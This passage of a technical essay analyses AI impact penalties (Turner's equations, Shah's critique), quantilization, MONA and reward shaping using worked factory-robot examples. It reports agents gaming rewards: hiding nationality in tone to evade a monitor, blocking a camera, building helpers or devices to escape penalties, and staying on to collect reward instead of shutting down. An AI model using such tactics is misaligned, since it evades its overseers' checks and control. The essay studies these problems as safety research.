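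Turner regarded the new scale as a partial answer. Under equation 3, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is λ/8.1, and at a discount of 0.996 it would be about λ/248. Under equation 5, the penalty is λ in both cases, so it no longer shrinks as the discount rises. But the robot incurs it only once and then keeps earning reward. At a discount of 0.996, λ would have to be about 247 before this robot accepted shutdown. Much lower values of λ were enough when Turner tried equation 5 in a small grid world, but there the agent could earn only a single reward of 1.

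Simulating several steps of waiting, as Turner and colleagues proposed, raises the lever robot's raw penalty to the full 10. It makes no difference in the factory, because the robot can still build the second machine however long it waits. Its optimal value with one machine therefore remains 18, and the raw penalty for building remains 2. To penalise the full gain of 10, the designer would have to compare expansion with what the robot can earn if it never builds, which requires specifying in advance which actions count as expansion.

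The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that the comparison with inaction can also fail if an agent can restrict its own later actions.

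## Tasks that take more than one step

The factory robot earns its reward in the same step that it presses the button, but most tasks give reward only at the end. In January 2021 a reader asked Turner how an agent under equations 3 to 5 could do such tasks. Suppose an agent earns reward for making paperclips, and all it can do in the next step is start moving its arm towards some wire. The movement earns no reward yet, but it lets the agent expect a paperclip sooner. This raises the agent's future value and the penalty applies, so the reader expected the agent to do nothing.

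Turner replied that the agent maximises a discounted sum over time, so it will take a step that earns nothing if the later reward is large enough. But he agreed that the penalty might be heavy. One reason he was dissatisfied with equation 5, the increase-only penalty, was that it "penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective." He had wanted something more like a rule that lets a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent could carry out plans with roughly the resources it already had, and would be seriously penalised only for gaining more. He didn't think the equations fully captured this, and he was pessimistic about finding a simple way to do so.

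### A two-step errand

Suppose a robot is one move away from a piece of wire. Moving earns no reward. At the wire it can make one paperclip for a reward of 1, and after that it can earn nothing. Idling leaves it where it is, and γ = 0.9.

The robot's future value is 0.9 before the move and 1 after it, a gain of 0.1. Idling for a step instead of moving would reduce its value by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. Under equation 5, the penalty for moving is therefore λ × 0.1/0.09, or about 1.11λ. Making the paperclip uses up the reward and lowers future value, so it isn't penalised. The whole task is worth 0.9 − 1.11λ, and the robot does it only when λ is below 0.81.

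Stopping the factory robot from expanding took a λ above 7.2. With λ that high, the robot also won't fetch a piece of wire. Moving the arm and building a second machine have the same penalty, because each is the best available action and neither earns an immediate reward. For the robot to fetch the wire at λ = 7.2, the paperclip would have to be worth about 8.9.

Removing the scale helps in this case. The penalty for moving falls to 0.1λ, so the robot runs the errand at any λ below 9. The unscaled penalty stops expansion once λ is above 4. A λ between 4 and 9 therefore allows the errand and stops expansion, which is what Turner wanted.

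### Longer and repeated jobs

That range doesn't last when the job gets longer. With n moves before the reward, equation 5 gives each move a penalty of λ/γ, and the robot does the job only if

λ < γⁿ⁺¹(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ)

When γ is close to 1, the right-hand side is roughly 1/n. At Turner's usual discount of 0.996, λ must be below about 0.097 for a job with ten moves and below about 0.008 for one with a hundred. In Turner's small test of equation 5, all of the agent's penalty came from following the best route to the goal, and none came from finishing the level.

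Without scaling, the robot does the job only if λ < γ/(n(1 − γ)), where n is the number of moves the job takes. At γ = 0.9 this limit is 9/n, so it is 3 for a job that takes three moves. As λ increases, the robot then gives up the job before λ is high enough to stop expansion.

Repetition is worse. Suppose each widget in the factory now takes two steps. The robot reaches for the button, then presses it, and its arm springs back. Building a second machine still takes one step and doubles the reward for each press. Starting with the arm away from the button, the plans are worth:

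| Penalty | Work with one machine | Build, then work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 8.53 |
| Increase-only, unscaled | 4.74 − 4.99λ | 8.53 − 5.93λ |
| Increase-only (equation 5) | 4.74 − 5.85λ | 8.53 − 6.37λ |

Idling is worth 0. Without scaling, working with one machine is better than idling only when λ is below 0.95, and expanding is better still at all those values. Under equation 5 the limit is 0.81, with the same result. When λ is a little above these limits, expanding is the only plan better than idling. The penalty therefore stops the robot from working with one machine before it stops it from expanding, and no value of λ makes this robot work without expanding.

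The robot incurs a penalty every time it reaches for the button. Each press lowers its future value, because its arm is out of position again, but a penalty that counts only increases gives no credit for that loss. The robot therefore incurs a penalty for every widget it makes this way, but only one penalty for building a machine.

Another reader pointed out that the agent may also prefer a worse task that gives a reward immediately to a better one that takes preparation. Suppose a robot can either press a button for a reward of 1 at every step, or repeatedly spend two steps preparing and collect 5 on the third. Without a penalty, the longer task is worth about 14.9 and the button 10. Under equation 5, the robot chooses the button once λ exceeds about 0.63, even though preparing doesn't give it any lasting resources. Turner agreed that tracking the agent's own reward seemed to penalise reasonable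 long-term thinking more than using separate auxiliary rewards did.

A designer can't avoid the problem by choosing jobs that take one step, because the designer also chooses how long a step is. The lever robot presses once per step and never incurs an increase-only penalty. Suppose the designer instead controls its arm ten times as often. Each press then takes ten small movements, and only the last earns the reward of 1. The discount per short step must be about 0.9895 for rewards to lose value over time at the same rate as before. The robot makes the same widgets at the same speed, but equation 5 now penalises nine of every ten movements, and the robot works only if λ is below about 0.10.

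That low limit is the price of using short steps to restrict the harm an agent can do in a single exempt step.

### Rohin Shah's algebra

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already made the general version of this objection to Turner. He assumed a deterministic world and a reward that depends only on the state. Under those assumptions,

V*(s) = R(s) + γV*(after the best action)

Q*(s,∅) = R(s) + γV*(after ∅)

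Subtracting the second line from the first removes R(s), so the denominator in equation 5, the value lost by idling, is γ times the numerator, the gain in future value. Whenever some action is better than idling, the penalty for the best action is λ/γ.

Shah then added up the penalties for an agent that follows the optimal plan forever after its first action. He got an infinite total and concluded that such an agent would always rather do nothing. But his sum leaves out the discount factors. The agent discounts a later penalty just as it discounts a later reward, so the total is

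γ × λ/γ + γ² × λ/γ + … = λ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 10λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most the agent can earn over the same steps is 9. Following the optimal plan over those steps can therefore be better than earning nothing, but only if λ is below 0.9. This limits λ, but it doesn't mean the agent must do nothing whatever the value of λ.

The correction doesn't resolve his main complaint, which was that the penalty oddly didn't depend on whether the optimal plan gains power. The assumption about R matters more, because when R rewards actions, the immediate reward no longer cancels, and a best action such as pressing the lever can have no penalty.

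Shah suspected that the unusual denominator was to blame, so he tried a constant scale. He also assumed that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is. The raw penalty for moving from one state to the next is then the rise in V*. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where V* never falls, the discounted penalties add up to

k[γV*(s₁) + γ²V*(s₂) + …] − λV*(s₀), where k = λ(1 − γ)/γ

The last term is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The remaining terms penalise the agent for each state it enters, in proportion to that state's optimal value.

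We can check this with two states. A robot earns 0.2 per step in state A and 1 per step in state B, which is one step away. With γ = 0.9, V*(B) = 10 and V*(A) = 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, so the direct penalty for moving to B is 0.8λ. In Shah's version, k = λ/9 and the discounts from the first step onward add up to 9, so a robot that moves has a total penalty of 10λ − 9.2λ = 0.8λ. A robot that stays in A has a total of 9.2λ − 9.2λ = 0, so moving adds 0.8λ, which matches the direct penalty.

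The penalty therefore discourages the agent from reaching states in proportion to how good they are under R, whether or not they give it any power.

The formula holds only where V* never falls, because the increase-only penalty ignores losses. A designer could extend it to every path by giving the agent credit for losses, which would also fix the two-step factory. The credit for each press would cancel most of the penalty for reaching. Without scaling, the robot would then work without expanding for λ between 4 and about 9.5. But the robot would also get credit for ruining its own prospects. At λ = 5, wrecking the factory would bring a credit of about 43, while a lifetime of work with one machine is worth less than 5.

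### Satisficing and quantilization

Shah thought the penalty had more in common with satisficing or quantilization than with measuring impact. Satisficing and quantilization both make an agent optimise less hard.

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955. A satisficer looks for an option that meets some aspiration level rather than the best one. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, covers more than 60 years of research on the idea. It reports that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty.

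A satisficing paperclip robot might stop at ten paperclips a day. That limits how many it makes, but not how it makes them. One well-known objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would surely meet the target.

Quantilization is Jessica Taylor's attempt to make the idea precise. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes the method. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top share q, such as the top 10%, in proportion to their probability in the base distribution.

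No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If one in a thousand of the human operators' plans would ruin the factory, a robot that picks at random from the top tenth ruins it at most one time in a hundred. The expected damage from any harm the designer forgot to mention is likewise at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple, whereas a strong optimiser might pick out the rotten one.

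Carey (2019) worked out when this gives the best guarantee in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The base behaviour must be adequate on average, and there must be a limit on how far the stated reward can underrate an action, though it may overrate one by any amount. He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged hopper was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over.

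The quantilizers did better than the ordinary learner on all three tasks. Picking from the top 1% was also substantially better than simply imitating the human demonstrations on the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the one where the theory gave a guarantee.

Quantilization and Turner's penalty both make the agent forgo some of the best plans under R, but they would treat the errand quite differently. People who make paperclips reach for wire all day, so a quantilizer would readily do the same, while taking over the world's steel supply would be extremely rare in the base distribution. The future-value penalty has no information about what is normal, and it gives the same penalty to any best step that earns nothing immediately.

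Quantilization also has problems with long tasks. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a robot picks from the top tenth separately at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely, rather than the ten times that a single choice would allow. Carey avoids this by ranking whole policies, which requires enough demonstrations of complete tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more basic objection that weaker optimisation restricts planning of every kind. Google DeepMind expects a significant loss of performance and doubts that the method would be worthwhile.

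### Whether the aim makes sense

Better mathematics might still save Turner's idea if the idea itself is clear, but he and Shah disagreed about whether it was. Shah said he didn't know what it would mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Optimising for X means acting over a period so that X goes up as much as possible, and becoming more able to optimise for X means doing something now so that X can go up more later. The only actions that do the first without the second are those that raise X immediately. The closest Shah could get to Turner's aim was therefore "be greedy", and he thought a greedy agent would be useless.

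Turner answered with a factory manager. The owner tells the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, and adds that anyone who increases production capacity or upgrades the machines will be fired. The manager can follow that instruction without being greedy, by foreseeing problems and preventing them while keeping capacity where it was. Turner then asked Shah to consider three plans:

- make ten paperclips a day;
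- make ten paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and run a conglomerate that could make millions a day and never does;
- take over the planet and make millions a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but the second obviously involves far more power. Turner thought this showed that there was a natural concept here, separate from any particular formula.

Shah replied that the manager's instruction makes sense only because the owner named the forbidden things, and even then he wasn't sure what it covered. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy another factory, switch to a different source of steel that might reduce defects, force the workers to stay longer, or spread propaganda that makes people hand over their paperclips. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought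 these were good questions and still had the intuition that the idea had some merit, but he put off a full answer.

I think Turner is right that the three plans differ, and Shah is right that V* doesn't draw the line in the right place.

A capable agent could take over the planet from the start, so its optimal value already includes most of the benefit of doing so, just as the factory robot's value of 18 already includes the second machine. V* also cannot serve as the altitude in Turner's comparison with the walker. Building the machine raises V* from 18 to 20, and reaching for the wire raises it from 0.9 to 1. Both are rises of 11%, so no band of permitted altitudes separates them.

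Equation 5 also handles Shah's repair case badly. If the factory's only machine breaks and the robot needs one step to mend it, the equation penalises the repair by 1.11λ, as much as building a new machine. Even preventing the breakdown can be penalised, because the equation compares each action with idling, and idling lets the machine break. Turner's manager was supposed to be free both to repair the machine and to prevent the breakdown.

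### Letting an overseer look ahead

Five years after the exchange over equation 5, Shah was the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for making short-sighted agents useful. In this method, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent looks only one step ahead, and an overseer supplies the foresight.

An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest R(s,a) + γE[V*(s')], and works out the second term for itself. A MONA agent learns to maximise

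R(s,a) + A(s,a)

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer might give 0.3 for moving the arm towards the wire, because it is obvious why that helps. The agent then has a reason to move its arm, and nothing in its objective depends on what it could earn later. No penalty is needed, so there is no λ to set.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

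In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, but not for tests that covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

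In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were nearly perfect, which shouldn't have been possible without knowing nationality. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

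The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the released results for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

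These settings were built to make cheating easy to find, and the two with language models had only two steps. The results are good evidence that the training rule removes the incentive it targets, but weaker evidence that it would do so in long, messy tasks.

### What approval costs

The overseer has to judge an action by how promising it looks, without seeing how it turned out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a second, frozen model. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that model through the tone of its summary, and the cheating came back. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and judges each action by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

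Approval must also be good enough to learn from. In the grid world, the original approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. The result is weak evidence for safety, but it shows that the original agent's good performance depended on more than short-sightedness.

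MONA also limits how clever the agent's plans can be. The reader who asked about paperclips had foreseen that the person giving the rewards might not see why the first steps towards a new kind of paperclip machine were helpful, and so wouldn't reward them. Farquhar and colleagues accept the point and give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. It could still exceed human performance, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made, and the agent can explain its reasons.

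In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say it is worth giving up brilliant but incomprehensible plans when a system is sufficiently superhuman. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct a system's cheating.

One compromise is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead and use approval for the rest. In the grid world, a longer horizon helped the agent do its job when the approval was noisy, but it also made cheating more likely. Nor can a longer horizon replace approval. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) studies agents that choose experiments by the information they expect to gain within a fixed number of steps. For any such horizon, there is a task in which the agent must first build something that takes one step longer than the horizon. The result doesn't cover agents with a separate score for useful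 preparations, such as approval.

Dividing a job into smaller steps multiplies the penalties for honest work under equation 5, but under MONA the overseer can approve each step, so the agent stays useful as long as someone can judge them all. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable harm, because MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

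The method also gives a practical answer to Shah's questions about the factory manager. Nobody has to define what counts as increasing capacity, because the overseer can approve of mending a machine and disapprove of buying a factory. But this protection depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer thinks a second machine would be useful and approves of each step towards it, the robot gets an immediate reward for expanding.

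## Reward functions that already pay for means

When an overseer approves a step because of what it leads to, the agent gets an immediate reward for a means. A reward function can do the same without an overseer, for example by rewarding partial progress. Designers often add such rewards because an agent that earns nothing until the end of a long job may take a very long time to learn how to do it.

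The future-value penalty exempts the immediate reward from R. This is harmless if R rewards only ends, such as widgets. But if R also rewards means, such as machines, part of the reward for gaining power is immediate and therefore exempt.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers call the practice of adding guiding rewards reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each move from s to s' then earns an extra

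γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Over an endless task, only the starting potential remains, so the total reward of every plan from s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the ranking of plans stays the same.

Other guiding rewards can lack this property. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle. The agent earned reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal in each circle as it earned riding towards it.

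The result has two practical conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if a task ends, the potential Φ left over must not depend on what the agent did, and that designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero in every final state. The second condition is that the added reward must take this form, because no other added reward that depends on the transition is safe in every environment, although some are safe in particular ones.

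### What shaping does to the penalties

Since every plan from s gains −Φ(s), so does the best plan. Writing V*' and Q*' for the values under the shaped reward,

V*'(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s) and Q*'(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The full-value penalty compares two actions from the same state. Both action values fall by the same Φ(s), so their difference doesn't change. The future-value penalty compares the states that follow, which may have different potentials:

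E V*'(after a) − E V*'(after ∅) = [E V*(after a) − E V*(after ∅)] − [E Φ(after a) − E Φ(after ∅)]

If Φ = V*, the two brackets are equal and the penalty is zero for every action in every state.

In the factory, that choice gives a potential of 18 with one machine and 20 with two. Building a second machine now earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0, pressing earns 1 + 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −0.8, and idling earns −1.8. The raw penalties are:

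| Action with one machine | Original reward | Shaped reward | Full-value penalty, before and after | Future-value penalty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.8 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Press | 1 | −0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 2 and 0 |

With two machines, pressing earns 0. Building and then pressing is therefore worth 0, pressing forever with one machine is worth −8, and idling is worth −18. Each plan is worth 18 less than before, so an agent without a penalty would behave the same way. But under the future-value penalty, the robot now expands at every λ, because the immediate reward now includes the whole benefit of the second machine.

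Φ = V* is an extreme choice, but according to Klassen's slides, a designer might try to approximate it because it would make the optimal value zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. Recent methods approximate V* automatically. *TACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents with an extra reward for the change in a potential that approximates the value of the state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a potential that rates how close a state is to the goal, and keeps improving it during training.

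The penalty weakens as such a potential gets closer to V*. If Φ is half of V*, the raw penalty for building falls from 2 to 1, and the λ needed to stop expansion without scaling rises from 4 to 8. If Φ is nine tenths of V*, the required λ rises to 40. A potential can also overshoot. If the designer adds 5 to the potential for each machine, the shaped optimal value is 13 with one machine and 10 with two, so an increase-only penalty does not penalise building the second machine but gives scrapping it a raw penalty of 3.

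The earlier difficulty, that rewards for states count as future value, is a special case. Suppose R gives a reward of γ for making a widget. Adding a potential of −1 to every state with a fresh widget on the bench turns this into a reward of 1 for being in such a state.

### Sparing work or ignoring shaping

The designer therefore has to accept one of two drawbacks. With the full-value penalty, the robot makes the same choices however the designer shapes R, provided the penalty isn't scaled, but it is penalised for ordinary work. The future-value penalty avoids this, but its size depends on how the designer divides the reward between now and later.

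This limitation also applies beyond Turner's formulas. Shaping can move any part of an action's advantage from future reward to immediate reward without changing what the agent prefers. So a penalty that stays the same under all such shaping cannot use R to separate the part of the advantage that is task reward from the part that is power.

Shaping can also affect the penalty through its scale. Turner's equation 2 divides by Q*(s,∅), which is 16.2 − 18 = −1.8 in the shaped factory. The negative denominator turns the penalty into a bonus, so the robot would gain 0.56λ from a press. Equation 5 divides by the loss from inaction, which stays at 1.8. A designer who wants the full-value penalty to ignore shaping should leave it unscaled or use equation 5's denominator.

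Shaping can also help the future-value penalty. In the factory where each widget takes two steps, no λ made the robot work without expanding, because reaching for the button was penalised. With one machine, reaching adds about 0.95 to future value. If the designer adds a potential of that size to states in which the arm is at the button, reaching and pressing with one machine are no longer penalised, but building still is. Without scaling, the robot then works without expanding at any λ above about 2.8.

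That potential covers the arm's position but not the number of machines. To choose it, the designer had to decide which means were harmless, and Turner hoped to avoid that kind of judgement.

### When people's choices supply R

A designer who writes R can look for shaping in it. But for many tasks, the designer learns R from people's behaviour or choices, and the data may not determine whether the learned R contains shaping. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data cannot determine about R, even in unlimited amounts.

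Demonstrations cannot distinguish a reward from a version of it with potential-based shaping, even if the demonstrators make mistakes in the way the theory assumes. The original and shaped factory rewards therefore fit the same demonstrations equally well, although the penalty for building is 2 under one and 0 under the other. Comparisons between complete histories cannot rule out any potential that has the same value in every starting state. If every history starts with one machine, the potential for two machines could still have any value.

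Some methods for learning rewards add a rule that selects a single reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with a normalisation. Such a rule contains no information about which rewards people regard as ends.

Skalse and colleagues prove that people's comparisons between fragments of a history determine the reward of every possible transition, provided people make errors in a known way and judge each fragment only by the reward within it. The second assumption is doubtful, because people often prefer a fragment for where it leads.

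*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflating reward and value. Let r be the reward for what people want as an end, and r̂ the reward function the agent receives. Then r̂ conflates the two if, after the designer rescales it and adds a constant, it equals

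(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. They judge policies by average reward per step, so their V* measures how much reward above that average an agent can expect from each state.

Their main example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it can stay indefinitely but receives a reward of −1 per step. From there, one more move takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on to the terminal goal, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

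Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/15. Always moving on earns an average of about 1.1 per step. Now let r̂ be 85% reward and 15% value, with the common state set to 0. The value part raises the instrumental goal's learned reward to about 1.7 per step, compared with an average of about 1.3 for moving on. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where its true average reward is −1. It switches from moving on to staying when the value share, β, reaches about 0.13.

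Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in their extended version shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900.

The second theorem shows how conflation can arise from people's choices. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state and judges each by the reward so far plus the value of where it ends. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the difference in V* between the end states. A standard learning method is based on the assumption that people judge by reward alone, so it fits the same choice with a difference in r̂. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, r̂ becomes V* plus a constant, which is complete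 conflation. Longer fragments produce a mixture of reward and value.

The third theorem applies this learned reward to the three-state example, where the agent stays at the instrumental goal even when M is small. With ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is enough to keep it there.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent could collect it repeatedly, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

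The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their exact definition to be too strict for real systems, though they think anticipated reward will strongly influence what those systems learn. The risk is greatest where the agent can rarely reach the states people most want and can stay in states that are merely useful.

### Paying once or at every step

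Marklund and colleagues don't discuss impact penalties, so what follows about Turner's formulas is an inference. If R is learned from choices that depend on value, R may immediately reward states that give the agent more power. A penalty that exempts immediate reward would then exempt part of the reward for gaining power.

This can happen in two ways. In the first, the learned reward works like shaping. Marklund and colleagues cite evidence that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one, which is Q*(s,a) − V*(s). The shaped rewards in the factory, 0, −0.8 and −1.8, equal these differences. A system that treats such feedback as reward therefore learns R with Φ = V* already added, and the future-value penalty is zero. The best policies don't change as long as the feedback is accurate.

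In the second, R pays the agent for holding a means, and pays again at every step. Suppose a learned reward gives the factory robot 1 for each step that ends with two machines, on top of the reward for pressing. Nothing cancels this payment. Expanding now gains the robot 18 more than steady work, up from 8, but the raw future-value penalty for building is still 2, because the first payment arrives with the building and is exempt. The robot incurs that penalty once and collects the payment forever. The unscaled results are:

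| Reward function | Extra reward from expanding | Future-value penalty for building | λ for work without expansion, future-value | λ for work without expansion, full-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R as written | 8 | 2 | above 4 | about 0.82 to 1 |
| Shaped with Φ = V* | 8 | 0 | none | about 0.82 to 1 |
| Pays 1 per step for a second machine | 18 | 2 | above 9 | none |

Shaping does not affect the full-value penalty, but the penalty works less well when the robot is rewarded for holding machines. It penalises every press and never idling, so a robot with two machines can avoid further penalties by sitting still while it collects a reward of 1 per step. For λ between 1 and about 3.6, the robot builds the second machine and then stops working, much like the agent on the ladder.

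In the three-state example, neither penalty would make the agent leave the instrumental goal, because staying there is the same as doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues also describe a case in which people want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting that reward, and each reward would be immediate and therefore exempt.

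### What to check in R

For each thing R rewards, the designer can ask whether people would still want to reward it if it led to nothing else. They would for a widget but not for an idle second machine. If R is written by hand, the designer can also set the rewards for finished work to zero and compare what different plans earn from the rest. In the original factory, every plan earns 0. In the shaped factory, every plan earns −18, and this constant total shows that the extra reward is a potential. When R rewards holding a machine, building at once earns 10 and never building earns 0, so R rewards a means.

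Rewards written by language models especially need this check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards don't have the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which path the agent prefers. A bonus at every step is worse because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task.

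If R contains known shaping, the designer can train the agent on the shaped reward and calculate the penalty from the original. This only requires adding Φ back to each estimated value before comparing them. The designer can also leave R alone and start the agent's value estimates at Φ. Bahrpeyma explains that for learners that keep a table of values, this has the same effect on learning as shaping, provided that adding a constant to every action value in a state doesn't change how the agent chooses. The equivalence may fail for neural networks.

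A learned R is harder to check because the designer can't switch off one part of it. But the designer can compare its discounted totals on pairs of long histories in which the same widgets are made at the same times but the number of machines differs. If the totals match, any reward for machines is only shaping, and the future-value penalty may be too small. If the history with more machines has a higher total no matter how long it runs, R rewards holding machines, and the designer should correct R before relying on either penalty.

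## Whose ability the penalty should measure

Any fault in R also affects a penalty that tracks R. The designer could instead track people's ability to pursue their own goals, or the agent's ability to pursue other goals, as Turner's early versions of the penalty did with auxiliary rewards. Turner moved to the agent's own reward in 2020 but had partly changed his mind within about a year.

### The agent's own goal

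Turner's case for tracking R starts from an auxiliary reward that looks like a good measure of power. The reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is active, and 0 otherwise. Money, allies and control over the off-switch all help an agent stay active, so the agent's value under this survival reward usually rises when it gains power. Turner thought that if the comparison extended a week ahead, a survival penalty would cover all the classic AI catastrophes without any information about human values.

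A survival penalty can miss gains in power because the agent gains power to do better on R, and survival is only a means to that. A capable agent may find a plan that greatly raises its optimal value under R without changing its survival value. In the factory, where nothing threatens the robot, even a simple plan does this. The robot's survival value is 10 with one machine or two, so a survival penalty on building the second is zero, although V* rises from 18 to 20.

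Turner also described a version in which the agent deliberately builds a device that watches its behaviour. Whenever the agent seems to be pursuing survival, the device keeps the agent's survival value at its starting level. Its measured ability to survive then never rises, and the agent can gain as much power as it likes for its real goal.

His remedy was to make R its own auxiliary reward. An agent cannot become better at pursuing R while its ability to pursue R stays the same. If the agent built a device that held it to its original value under R, the device would also stop the agent from benefiting.

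The agent maximises the adjusted reward, and Turner relied on V* as an upper limit on the adjusted reward the agent could expect. But the limit is loose: under the unscaled increase-only penalty with λ = 5, the factory robot's best plan is steady work, worth 10, while V* is 18. If the robot could escape the penalty, it could expand and get 18, but V* would still be 18.

Stuart Armstrong described a way for an agent to escape the penalty, though Turner credits someone called Ofer with pointing out the problem first. Suppose the agent starts building a helper to pursue R on its behalf. If the agent finishes on schedule, the helper is programmed to hold the agent still for one step and then start work. If the agent pauses for a step while building, it finishes the helper a step late, but the helper starts work at once. The helper starts work at the same time in both cases, so the future value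 is the same whether the agent builds or idles, and the penalty is zero. Once the helper is running, the agent can idle forever without a penalty while the helper gathers power.

Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own later actions, which can change what V* measures. Turner basically agreed. He noted that none of his other improvements had solved the problem, which was some evidence that it was hard.

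### Goals the agent is not pursuing

Rohin Shah thought Turner had lost most of what made the penalty useful by dropping the auxiliary rewards. Turner had explained impact as a change in how much an agent expects to be able to achieve. Shah pointed out that an agent with perfect planning in a predictable world never sees such a change in its own prospects. The factory robot with one machine already knows that it will build a second. Its prospects are worth 18 now, and so is having 20 a step from now, which means the robot learns nothing new by building the machine.

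Turner's equations still produce a penalty in this case because they compare the plan with a step of idling. Shah described this as starting from a "dumber" belief and expected its effect to vary widely between environments.

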